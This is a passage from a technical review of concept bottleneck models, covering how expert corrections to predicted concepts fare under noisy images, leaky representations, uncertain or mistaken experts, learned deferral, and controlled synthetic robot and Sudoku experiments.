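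Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues draw the same conclusion for CelebA, because MixCEM's 62.5% is above the estimated floor. But the probabilistic CBM did just as well on the noisy faces without any information from the image. MixCEM seems to have fallen back on its constants for these faces, as it should when the residuals are useless. The residuals did help on clean faces, where full correction brought MixCEM to 69.2% and the probabilistic CBM to 63.0%.

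When 40% to 80% of the concepts were corrected on CelebA, both MixCEM and the probabilistic CBM fell below the estimated floor. Poisoning can't fully explain this, because the probabilistic CBM has no comparable bypass. The floor assumes a predictor that uses only the corrected concepts, whereas a CBM also uses the encoder's predictions for the uncorrected ones, which can be worse than no information when the image is noisy.

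The plain CBM did better than MixCEM on noisy CIFAR-10 images. With 40% of the concepts corrected, it reached 72.0%, compared with 67.6% for MixCEM, and it stayed ahead up to full correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nevertheless write that MixCEM has the best intervention curve on every task. On these images, MixCEM was also below the floor at every stage of correction, which they attribute to mistakes in the concept labels, which came from CLIP. A plain CBM is a reasonable and much simpler choice for a team whose concepts cover the task and whose images may be noisy.

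Without corrections, MixCEM helps less. On CUB with 22 concepts and 5% noise, MixCEM reached 29.7% and the CEM 24.1%, compared with roughly 74% for both on clean photographs. Beyond 10% noise, MixCEM did no better than the other models until the program started correcting concepts.

On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was at most about two points below that of the best concept-based model on each task, and it took about 4% longer per image than a CEM. Like the intervention-aware CEM, MixCEM can also learn to choose which concept an expert should check next. On noisy CUB photographs, MixCEM with this learned selection responded to corrections better than any other model in the comparison.

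### Blur, house numbers and misleading backgrounds

Besides adding noise, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blurred, rotated, rescaled and shrank the test images. On images shrunk to 25% of their size, a fully corrected MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the CEM and the intervention-aware CEM.

One test of MixCEM changed the domain of digit images. The models learned to predict whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a quarter of the highest possible total. Five of the digits had concept labels. At test time, photographed house numbers replaced the handwriting. With all five labelled digits corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above the intervention-aware CEM's and 3 above the probabilistic CBM's. The 31-point lead is weak evidence about poisoning because the CEM had trouble learning the task. The 3-point lead is more informative because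 it shows that MixCEM gained little over the probabilistic CBM, which uses only the corrected concepts, even though six of the 11 digits were unlabelled.

Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds by pasting the birds from CUB onto new backgrounds, so that each species appears against one kind of scene in training. The yellow-headed blackbird, for example, always appears on an aircraft carrier in the training images and in a sauna in the test images. A model can learn to recognise the aircraft carrier instead of the bird, and a bypass lets that clue reach the label predictor even after an expert has described the bird correctly.

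With a quarter of the concept groups labelled, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the changed backgrounds, with and without corrections. After full correction, it led the intervention-aware CEM by more than 10 points. But with all 112 concepts and no corrections, the plain CBM, the hybrid model and the probabilistic CBM all beat MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant concept vectors keep a model from learning the background clue because they cannot carry it. MixCEM's uncertainty rule may also be less useful here. A sauna background is sharp and ordinary, and an encoder that associates saunas with another species could be confidently wrong about the bird.

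In all of these tests, the program supplied the true concept values however damaged the image was. A real expert can't do that if the X-ray is too dark to show the joint, so she has to leave the narrowing uncorrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may not fully block the poisoned information then. Even when the expert can read everything, her corrections may not fully restore accuracy. On AwA2 with nine concepts, full correction brought MixCEM to 98% accuracy on clean images but about 84% on noisy ones.

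### Letting the image choose the formula

A newer design limits how the image can affect the answer. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single label predictor with a short list of formulas, called experts. Each formula uses only the concepts, and a selector uses the image to choose which formula applies.

In the two-coin task, the model needs only two formulas, "the label equals *c*" for images that contain *u* and "the label is 0" for images that don't. The selector supplies the missing information about *u*, so the model can be fully accurate even though only *c* has labels.

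Correcting the concept values doesn't change which formula the selector chose, so if noise caused it to choose the wrong one, that error remains. But the damage is limited. Suppose the noise hides *u* completely, so the selector's choice is unrelated to *u*. After an expert corrects *c*, the answer is always right when *c* is absent, because both formulas give 0, and right half the time when *c* is present. Accuracy is then 75%, which equals the floor. It would be lower only if the selector systematically confused the two kinds of image, and even then it would be at least 50%. A bypass that adds a number to the score has no such limit. On real tasks the limit depends on the formulas, but a user can read all of them in advance and check what would happen if the wrong one were chosen.

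### Inputs altered on purpose

Noise and odd backgrounds arise by accident, but someone can also alter an image deliberately to change which concepts the model predicts. Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe three such attacks in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. Erasure removes a concept from the model's predictions, introduction adds one, and confounding does both. All three leave the predicted label unchanged, so a user who checks only the label won't notice the attack.

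In the toy knee model, suppose a patient has spurs but no narrowing, and the encoder correctly outputs 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 0.4, and the model correctly predicts severe disease. An attacker then changes the image so that the encoder outputs 0.45 for spurs and 1 for narrowing. The score is still 0.4, but the outputs now indicate narrowing and no spurs. If the radiologist corrects only the narrowing, setting it to 0, the score drops to −0.6 and the model wrongly predicts that the disease isn't severe. Correcting only one finding also did harm with the encoder that swapped the two. In a plain CBM, correcting every concept removes all effects of such an attack. If the model had a bypass, the attacker could target that too, and correcting the concepts wouldn't undo the effect.

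Sinha and Zhang mention training that smooths the concept space as a defence, so that small changes to the image affect the concepts less. They also list CEMs as one of two designs, out of ten, that are robust to perturbation. That classification is hard to reconcile with the noise tests, in which the CEM's accuracy on CUB fell to 9.7%, lower than the plain CBM's.

Attackers can also target the concepts. In the backdoor attack that Sinha and Zhang describe, a particular combination of concept values is a trigger that makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. Correcting the concepts does not protect against this, because the fault is in the label predictor. If a patient's true findings matched the trigger, an expert who entered them correctly would activate it. One proposed defence takes a majority vote among several simpler classifiers.

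## What if the expert is unsure or wrong?

Unlike a program that copies the true concept values, a human expert can be unsure or misread an image, and her mistakes can overwrite correct predictions. An expert who was right 95% of the time and filled in all 112 CUB concepts would get between five and six wrong per bird, while the encoder gets about four wrong. In a test on cartoon robots, Skirzyński and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3% by entering correct answers for every concept, but only to 90.6% with a simulated expert's answers and 87.5% with a language model's.

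### Mistakes and honest doubt

Some mistakes are random slips, which can affect any concept. An expert who slips on 5% of the values she enters makes fewer mistakes when she enters fewer values. A second reader would catch most of these slips.

Other mistakes cluster on hard concepts. Suppose an expert fills in ten concepts and is right 90% of the time on average. She may be 90% reliable on each, or always right about eight and guessing at the other two. In the second case, asking her about those two concepts adds nothing useful. Selecting concepts by uncertainty may lead to this, because a hidden tail is hard for both the encoder and a person to identify. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes a probabilistic CBM whose uncertainty about a concept rises when the relevant part of the image is obscured. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*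 (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the input itself. This distinction matters because a person can help with plumage that is unfamiliar to the model, but not with a tail behind a branch.

An expert who says she can't see the tail hasn't made a mistake. But she can usually only choose "present" or "absent", so she has to guess, and the model treats her guess as certain.

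### Entering 0.7 instead of 1

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let the expert enter a probability, which replaces the encoder's value. The label predictor then runs as usual. If the radiologist in the toy knee model is only 70% sure of the spur that the encoder missed, she enters 0.7. The probability of severe disease then rises from 0.45 to 0.69, whereas entering 1 would raise it to 0.80. In a CEM, the label predictor would receive 0.7 times the "present" vector plus 0.3 times the "absent" vector.

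Replacing the encoder's value also discards the encoder's evidence. If the radiologist can't judge the narrowing and enters 0.5 in place of the encoder's 0.9, the probability of severe disease falls from 0.45 to 0.35, although she has no evidence against narrowing. Combining the two estimates would avoid this. If half of all knees have narrowing, and the encoder and the expert err independently, Bayes' rule combines the encoder's 0.9 and an expert's 0.7 into about 0.95.

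Collins and colleagues first simulated uncertain experts on UMNIST, a dataset they built from handwritten digits. Each example contains ten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The concepts record which digits are 1s, and the task is to count them. To add uncertainty, controlled by a parameter δ, they gave each 1 a random concept value between 1 − δ and 1 and each 0 a random value between 0 and δ, then blended the opposite digit into the image to match.

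CBMs and CEMs trained only on certain labels gained significantly less from interventions even when δ was low, and the CEM's drop was especially sharp at δ = 0.6. One possible reason is that uncertainty shifts the sum of the concept values. With eight ones and δ = 0.4, the ten values add up to about 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8, so a label predictor that sums them would predict 7 instead of 8. At δ = 0.6, one value in six also falls on the wrong side of 0.5.

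Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss, probably because the label predictor can learn to undo this shrinkage. With half the concepts entered, CEMs trained at δ = 0.2 or 0.4 performed better at test values of 0.4 and 0.6 than a CEM trained on certain labels. The training level didn't have to match the expert's, but training with too much uncertainty lowered performance. Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern on CheXpert, where the models used 13 findings on a chest X-ray to predict whether the image was normal. When they labelled only half the concepts in UMNIST, interventions lowered the plain CBM's accuracy, and uncertain values lowered it further.

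CheXpert also records real doubt, with about 5% of its annotations marked "uncertain". Interventions worked better when Collins and colleagues entered a value above zero for these findings, because this distinguished "uncertain" from "absent". This fits the earlier result on CUB, where entering 0 for hidden body parts did a great deal of harm. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the idea to concept labels written by language models, measuring each label's uncertainty and using it in training.

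### Answers from 89 people

The original CUB annotators marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These marks have to be converted to numbers before a model can use them, and Collins and colleagues found that the choice of numbers could change accuracy dramatically. The marks also don't record which alternatives the annotator had in mind. An annotator may be torn between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the annotator's doubt over every option, including those already ruled out, made interventions substantially worse.

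Collins and colleagues therefore recruited 89 people online and asked them for probabilities directly. Each person rated all 28 concept groups for two birds, choosing the plausible values and dragging a bar to set the probability of each. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 ratings. About half the images were ones that several CBMs and CEMs had misclassified, so the set is harder than ordinary CUB.

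Most people were reasonably well calibrated (things they rated 70% likely were true about 70% of the time), but a few were very poorly calibrated. The overall result looks better than it should because people correctly gave zero to many rare values, such as purple. In general, they set high probabilities too high and low ones too low. Their answers clustered at 0, 100 and 50, where the bar started. People who rated the same photograph often disagreed, particularly about wing shape and wing pattern. Some of the apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds, since Collins and colleagues treated the typical values for the species as the truth.

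CEMs struggled with these answers, and training on the older uncertainty marks recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Collins and colleagues also tested an idealised order of questions, in which a program with access to the true species and the person's answers entered whichever remaining answer helped most at each step. Accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the answers left until the end, often including the colour of the bird's upperparts, were harmful. Stopping early would have been more accurate than entering every answer, although a real system can't identify the harmful answers this way. The answers came from crowdworkers, and ornithologists might have given fewer harmful ones.

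An expert might help without supplying a concept's value. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a model that attaches an uncertainty to each concept and uses it when refining the predictions. In one test, the researchers flipped some predictions to create high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct predictions. They then corrected only the uncertainties, marking the mistakes as unreliable and the correct predictions as reliable, and both concept and task performance improved. A radiologist could do something similar by flagging a suspicious value, but the flags in this test were simulated and always correct.

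### When overwriting pays

Let *A* be the set of cases in which the system asks the expert about one particular concept. Outside *A* nothing changes. Inside it, the expert's errors replace the encoder's, so if a false "present" and a false "absent" cost the same, the expected concept error changes by

$$P(A)\,\big[\text{encoder's accuracy on } A - \text{expert's accuracy on } A\big].$$

Overwriting a concept prediction lowers the error only if the expert is more accurate than the encoder on that concept and those cases, regardless of which is more accurate overall.

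Suppose an encoder correctly identifies whether bone spurs are present in 90% of knee X-rays. It is right on 60% of the fifth of X-rays where it is least certain, and on 97.5% of the rest. A radiologist is right 80% of the time on both groups. If she replaces the encoder's prediction on every X-ray, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If she replaces it only on the uncertain X-rays, accuracy rises to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 94%.

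A second radiologist is also right 80% of the time overall, but she struggles with the same X-rays as the encoder and is right on only 55% of them. Asking her about those X-rays lowers accuracy to 89%. If missing a spur does more harm than a false alarm, an expert who makes more errors overall but rarely misses a spur may be worth asking.

### A model that decides whether to ask

Ordinary interventions depend on the expert noticing errors. People do this to some extent. In a study by Bogani and colleagues, the odds that a participant changed any concept were about a fifth as high when the model's concepts were right as when they were not. But checking 112 values takes time. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to decide when to ask the expert, using a method called learning to defer.

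Each concept predictor has three possible outputs, "present", "absent" and "ask". With true value *c*, model answer ĉ, expert answer *h* and a cost κ per question, the ideal loss for one concept is

$$\begin{cases}\mathbb{1}[\hat{c} \neq c] & \text{if the model answers},\\ \kappa + \mathbb{1}[h \neq c] & \text{if it asks},\end{cases}$$

where the bold 1 counts an error as one. Pugnana and colleagues add this up over all the concepts and the task label, since the label predictor can ask for the final answer too. Counting errors doesn't give a smooth quantity that training can reduce step by step, so they minimise a substitute. In its cross-entropy version, with *q* for the probabilities of the three outputs, the loss for a concept is

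$$-\log q_c \;-\; (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{1}[h=c]\,\log q_{\text{ask}} \;-\; \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[h\neq c]\,\big(\log q_{\text{present}} + \log q_{\text{absent}}\big).$$

The first term rewards the correct answer, the second rewards asking the expert when she is right, and the third rewards answering without her when she is wrong.

For a given image, let *p* be the probability of the likelier concept value and *a* the probability that the expert is right. At the minimum of the average loss, the output for that value is proportional to *p* + κ(1 − *a*), and the "ask" output is proportional to (1 − κ)*a*. "Ask" is the larger of the two when

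$$a - \kappa > p.$$

With no penalty for consulting the expert (κ = 0), this is the break-even rule. If the model assigns a 70% probability to a spur and the expert is right on 80% of such images, the three outputs are 0.39 for "present", 0.17 for "absent" and 0.44 for "ask", so the question goes to the expert. At κ = 0.15, the model's own prediction is used instead, because 0.80 − 0.15 is less than 0.70.

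Learning *a* requires the expert's own answers on the training images as well as the true labels. A model trained on one radiologist's answers may therefore select the wrong questions for another. The proof that the substitute loss leads to the right decisions also assumes that the concept predictors and the label predictor are trained separately, though joint training gave similar results in practice.

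Pugnana and colleagues varied the expert's accuracy on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples. The table shows results for the version that can ask the expert only about concepts, with no penalty for asking.

| Expert's accuracy on concepts | Values the expert supplied | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0% | about 84% | about 83% |
| 60% | 2% | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| 80% | 55% | 88.4% | 81.6% |
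| 100% | almost 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

The expert, who was right 80% of the time, was less accurate than the encoder overall, yet concept accuracy rose by about four points. These figures imply that the encoder was right about 98% of the time on the values that stayed with the encoder and only about 72% of the time on those passed to the expert.

The effect of cost also follows the rule. A model choosing between two values is always at least 50% sure of the more likely one, so it should stop asking a perfect expert when the cost κ reaches 0.5, an 80% accurate expert at 0.3, and a 60% accurate expert at 0.1. In the experiments, the model stopped asking at almost exactly these costs.

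Asking for the final label can help when the concepts are incomplete. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the concepts couldn't distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking, the full model reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the version that could ask only about concepts, and the full model still classified about 82% of the images itself. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds a third option, in which the system combines its own judgement with the human's instead of choosing between them.

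### Better concepts, same answers

The 80% expert improved the concepts but left task accuracy at about 82%, within the normal variation of a test on 200 examples. Similarly, on CUB, Pugnana and colleagues drew the expert's concept answers at random according to the original annotators' recorded doubt. A model that could use the expert's answers about concepts was then no more accurate on the task than one that could use the expert only for the species.

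The toy knee model shows how this can happen. Suppose some patients have both spurs and narrowing, and the encoder outputs 0.45 for spurs and 1 for narrowing. The spur prediction counts as wrong because it is below one half, but the score is 0.9 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.4, so the model correctly predicts severe disease. Now an expert who is right 80% of the time enters the spur value. For four patients in five she enters 1, and the model's prediction stays correct. For the fifth she enters a definite 0 where the encoder had output 0.45, so the score drops to −0.5 and the prediction becomes wrong. Accuracy on spurs has risen from 0% to 80%, while task accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80%.

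The deferral loss also counts every concept equally. The model may therefore defer to the expert on concepts that hardly affect its prediction, and a few new errors on important concepts can cancel many improvements on others. But a few expert answers can be enough to correct a prediction if they concern the right concepts. For one photograph of a sparrow in CUB, the model deferred on only five of the 112 concepts, including some about parts that grass or the bird's pose had hidden. The simulated expert's answers weren't all correct, but they changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

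## Which broken assumption does the damage in a controlled test?

On a natural dataset, several assumptions usually fail together. CUB has noisy, missing and subjective labels, so when corrections help less than expected, the cause could be the labels, the concept list or leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues built two synthetic tasks to separate these causes. They wrote the labelling rule for each task, and a program draws the images and records every true concept value. This lets them break one assumption, keep the images and task labels fixed, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the rule is known, anyone can also calculate the best accuracy a given concept list allows.

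### Robots with a known rule

The first task is to sort cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot gets a score

$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,\text{pointy feet} - 3\,\text{knees} - 2\,\text{elbows} - 16.5,$$

where each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. The robot is a Glorp with probability σ(4.2*s*), where σ is the sigmoid function. Take a robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features. Its score is 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. With knees, the score would be −1.5 and it would almost certainly be a Drent. The two types are equally common, and a model that knew every feature would be right 99% of the time.

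The models are trained on 3,800 pictures and tested on 10,000. Each picture is only 32 pixels wide, which makes the knees very hard to detect.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared five concept sets:

- seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy but not whether there are elbows;
- 12 concepts that a person might list after looking at the training pictures, with six foot designs in place of "pointy feet";
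- the same 12 concepts with labels from CLIP instead of the true labels;
- 12 concepts written by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- 12 concepts from a ready-made vocabulary.

Corrections came from an oracle that is always right, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time, or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025. The language model received a sharper picture, 224 pixels wide.

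The four architectures were a plain CBM that passes on only 0s and 1s, a CEM, a probabilistic CBM and an energy-based CBM. The energy-based CBM learns to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together.

The program asks about a robot only if the answers could plausibly change the prediction. For a set of concepts *S*, it adds up the probabilities of all the answers *a* that would flip the predicted label:

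$$\text{resp}(S) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid S)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \neq \hat{y}^{a}].$$

If the knees are the only concept that could flip the label and the encoder gives them a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the program requests expert input. The program skips robots for which no permitted set of concepts scores above 0.2, so a confident mistake by the encoder can go uncorrected. In this test, "full correction" means correcting every concept, but only for robots that pass this filter.

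| Concept set | Plain CBM before correction | After full correction by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| 12 concepts from the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

An ordinary network reached about 88%, so corrections made the CBM the better model only with the concepts from the rule.

### One concept that the encoder cannot read

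The rule explains the numbers in the first row. Without the elbows, the knees determine which label is more likely for about 31% of robots. An encoder that detects everything else but guesses the knees gets half of those robots wrong, for an accuracy of 84.4%, almost exactly the measured 84.5%. With the true knee values, the best possible accuracy is about 93%. The remaining errors come mainly from the missing elbow values, which no correction can supply.

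A predictor that ignored the knees could reach about 91%. Most of the gain from correction therefore makes up for errors caused by the model treating a guess as a definite 0 or 1. A CBM that gave unreadable concepts less weight might have required much less expert correction, but useful corrections would also have changed its predictions less.

### A concept list drawn from too few examples

The annotators' list can't describe the feet of 40% of the test robots, and the fully corrected CBM was right about only 77% of those robots.

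The rule sets the same limit. When a robot's feet are unknown, even the best possible predictor that knows the other six concepts is right only 77.4% of the time. Better encoders and more corrections can't raise this figure. The missing distinction explains almost all of the shortfall on these robots.

The other three architectures can carry extra information from the image, so they might have made up for the missing concept, but they failed for different reasons.

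The probe described earlier showed that the CEM's vectors contained the shape of the new feet, but the label predictor hardly used this information. On familiar designs, changing flat feet to pointy ones raised the CEM's log-odds for "Glorp" by 7.6 to 13.3, depending on the training run. On new designs, the rise was below 2 in three of the four runs.

Corrections in the probabilistic CBM insert constant vectors. Once every concept has been corrected, the label predictor receives the same input for two robots that differ only in foot design, which is not a listed concept. Even when the answers were true, corrections lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on the robots the program asked about.

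The energy-based CBM predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept, and then switches to predicting it from the concepts. The first correction therefore discards what the image showed about the feet. Learning the concepts also made the image-based prediction worse. When Skirzyński and colleagues switched off the concept part of the model's training, average accuracy before correction rose from about 75% to 82% over four runs, with gains on both familiar and new feet.

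### Giving the model its own answers

The table's third row uses the same concepts and robots as the second, but the labels come from CLIP. Full correction brought accuracy close to chance (50%). The corrections were true, so the harm must come from how the model uses them.

A CBM trained on CLIP's labels passes on continuous scores instead of 0s and 1s. A correction replaces a score with the 95th or 5th percentile of the training scores. This always erases the exact score and can also change the model's prediction about the concept.

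To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions on the same robots and concepts, this time using the model's own answers. They entered "present" if the model rated a concept more likely present than absent, and "absent" otherwise. These entries never reverse the model's prediction for a concept, so any drop in accuracy comes from erasing the scores. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots the program asked about.

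| Concept set and model | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule, plain CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| From the rule, CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Labelled by CLIP, CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model, CBM | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| From a vocabulary, CBM | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The plain CBM in the first row already passes on 0s and 1s, so entering its own answers changes nothing. The CEM loses 16.4 points when it receives its own answers, but it scores 34.4 points higher with the true answers than with its own, so correction still helps. With automated concepts, the true answers are no better than the model's own. The label predictor was relying on leakage, meaning details of the scores that any definite answer removes.

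The diagnostic needs no expert and no labels beyond the task label. It can't fully isolate leakage, because turning a score into a percentile also removes warranted uncertainty and can give the label predictor unusually extreme values.

In an independent test on CIFAR-10, Park compares a model that uses continuous CLIP scores to a CBM with 0/1 concepts trained on CLIP's labels. After 50 corrections in random order, the first had fallen from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the second had risen from 86.8% to 89.3%. Machine labels alone therefore don't make corrections harmful, and the continuous scores are the more likely cause. But the "true" values in this test also came from CLIP, so it can't show what happens when an expert disagrees with CLIP.

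### Two answerers with the same average

The simulated expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's answers brought 42% of the gain available from perfect answers, and the language model's brought only 11%. The difference comes from where they made their mistakes. The expert was right about the knees for 80% of robots, while the language model was right for 50%, no better than the encoder.

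Skirzyński and colleagues checked this by swapping the two sets of answers about knees and leaving everything else as it was. The next table shows the plain CBM's accuracy with the seven concepts from the rule, starting from 84.5%.

| Whose answers | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
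| Expert, with the language model's knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Swapping one concept swapped the results. Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The expert also helped more when she answered one question than when she answered seven. The first question is usually about the knees, where her 80% accuracy is clearly better than guessing. Later questions are about parts that the encoder probably reads better than she does, so her mistakes replace correct values. This is an example of the break-even rule for deferral, and a system that asked her only about the knees would have benefited most from her answers.

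With the 12 concepts from the training pictures, the gap between the expert and the language model almost closed. One answer from the expert raised accuracy from 77.6% to 81.8%, and one from the language model raised it to 80.5%. A newer language model might well be able to read the knees in the sharper picture, but its average accuracy over all concepts wouldn't show whether it could.

### A single weight set to zero

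CBM users can also restrict the label predictor to agree with what they already know. For example, a clinic might require that a symptom never lower the estimated risk. If training would otherwise give that symptom a negative weight, the constraint holds the weight at zero.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested what such a restriction does to corrections under a second rule, in which one type is rare:

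$$s = 5\,\text{closed mouth} + 8\,\text{pointy feet} - 5\,\text{knees} + 2.$$

Only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees get a negative score, so one robot in eight is a Drent. A model that always predicts "Glorp" is right 87.5% of the time.

They set the weight on knees to zero. This looks reasonable, because knees are common in both types and the encoder detects them barely better than chance. Training accuracy even rose from 88.0% to 88.1%. The next table shows the CBM's lead over the ordinary network, in percentage points, after up to three perfect corrections.

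| Concept set | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule | +10.2 | −0.3 |
| From the training pictures | +6.9 | −8.0 |

A quarter of all robots have an open mouth and flat feet, and half of those have knees. A label predictor that ignores knees can't tell the two halves apart, so even with perfect concept values its accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. The expert can still mark whether a robot has knees, but doing so no longer changes the prediction. An accuracy check before deployment misses the problem because the encoder's guesses about knees were useless, so the predictor's weight on knees mattered only once someone supplied the true value.

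The architectures also differ on the rare type, where the expert has to catch exceptions. With the concepts from the rule, one perfect correction raised accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2% in the plain CBM and from 86.4% to 93.2% in the CEM. The probabilistic CBM stayed at 87.5%. It learns its vectors for "present" and "absent" by matching its concept detector, which was at chance on two of the three concepts in the rule. The two vectors for such a concept end up almost identical, so swapping one for the other changes little. The energy-based CBM fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after the first correction, when it switched from the image to its poor concept predictions, and recovered to 93.7% only with full correction.

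### Sudoku boards and the cost of checking

The second task concerns routine work, where a model should decide most cases alone and refer the doubtful ones to a person. The model receives a picture of a completed Sudoku board and decides whether it is valid. Each of the 27 concepts corresponds to one row, column or block, and is present if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 concepts are present.

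Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with handwritten digits and small pencil marks. Each cell was either 50 or 10 pixels wide. The model defers a board if its estimated probability of validity is too close to one half, with the cut-off chosen so that the boards it does settle reach 99% accuracy on validation data. A person then checks individual concepts on the deferred boards, in the order of expected change per unit of cost described earlier. The score is

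work saved = share of boards settled − share of all concepts checked.

Suppose a model settles 80 of 100 boards alone, and a person settles seven more by checking three concepts on each of the other 20. Those 60 checks cover about 2% of the 2,700 concepts, so the work saved is 87% − 2% = 85%.

Even rare misreadings affect many boards in this task. With large cells, the model read 99.7% of digits and 97.5% of concepts correctly, but 25% of boards had at least one wrong concept. With small cells, it read 98.9% of digits correctly, but 59% of boards had a wrong concept. Each board has 81 digits, so if errors were independent, these rates would put a wrong digit on 22% of boards with large cells and 59% with small ones. One misread digit can spoil a row, a column and a block at once. Such errors made a valid board look invalid on 10% of all test boards with large cells and 28% with small ones.

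| Model | Large cells: no checks | Up to three | All 27 | Small cells: no checks | Up to three | All 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Energy-based CBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

Many of the averages for work saved in the table are uncertain by around ten points, because in some training runs no cut-off reached 99% and the model deferred every board. The order of the models is therefore less reliable than the pattern within the plain CBM, which Skirzyński and colleagues examined in more detail. For that model, the first few checks on each board settled the most boards per check. With large cells, one check settled 19% of the deferred boards, three settled 35%, and all 27 settled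 only 61%. Average work saved peaked at three checks per deferred board with large cells and eight with small ones. A team that used the validation boards to choose the number of checks for each training run would have saved, on average, 3.1 points more work with large cells and 11.9 points more with small ones than with no checks, which is within about 0.6 points of the best possible choice.

A board can remain doubtful even after a person has verified all 27 concepts, because the label predictor learned from examples that broken constraints make a board less likely to be valid, but not that a single one rules validity out. When a board violated two constraints, the minimum for an invalid board, the plain CBM still gave it an 89% chance of being valid. With four violations, the figure was 54%. About 42% of the boards deferred with large cells would have stayed deferred whatever the person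 checked.

The repair is simple here because the rule for a valid board is known and can be written into the label predictor. The label is then certain once all the concepts are verified, and wrong task labels in training don't affect the predictor. With 30% of those labels flipped, a learned label predictor lost about five points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about 20.

### What should carry over to real tasks

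The effect sizes and the ranking of the models both depend on invented weights and tiny pictures, so these tables are not a sound basis for choosing an architecture for a clinic. The CEM saved the most work on clear Sudoku boards with every concept checked, while the plain CBM saved the most on blurred boards.

Limits set by the available information should also apply to other kinds of images, because they don't depend on what the images show. If two cases need different answers but have identical concept values, no correction can separate them, whether the missing concept is a foot shape or a sign on an X-ray. Verghese and colleagues likewise found that interventions on bird photographs did more harm when the concept set was less complete. An expert's average accuracy will also be misleading wherever her errors fall on the concepts the encoder can't read. A weight that looks useless before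 correction may be the only way her answer can affect the prediction.

An experiment on real images gives some direct support to the result on automated concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a CBM trained on human labels with a label-free CBM on Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion photographs with seven concepts marked by clinicians. They also compared them on the first 25 species of CUB, with each photograph labeled separately.

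| Dataset and labels | No correction | A few concepts | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 73.6% (up to two) | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, label-free | 69.7% | 60.0% (up to two) | 68.8% |
| CUB, human labels | 39.6% | 42.5% (up to ten) | 70.6% |
| CUB, label-free | 84.8% | 83.3% (up to ten) | 44.5% |

On both datasets, corrections helped the models with human labels and hurt the label-free models. On CUB, the label-free model without correction beat the human-label model with full correction by 14 points, so the model that responds well to an expert isn't always the one to deploy. The CUB figures come from a single training run.

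How strongly a correction changes the scores may also matter. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an intervention with adjustable strength, which worked best at a mild setting. That setting raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB, though on CUB it turned about 440 right answers into wrong ones while fixing about 830 errors. A control that shuffled which concept each label referred to indicated that the benefit depended on matching the right concepts. A milder correction might preserve some of the information that a full replacement erases, but nobody has yet tried it on the robots.

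## Do people who can correct concepts decide better?

In a simulated test, researchers score the model's answer after a program has corrected the concepts. In a clinic, the doctor makes the decision and uses the model's prediction only as advice. She may correct a concept and then ignore the new prediction, or notice a mistake without editing anything. Researchers therefore have to measure her final decisions to find out whether editable concepts help her.

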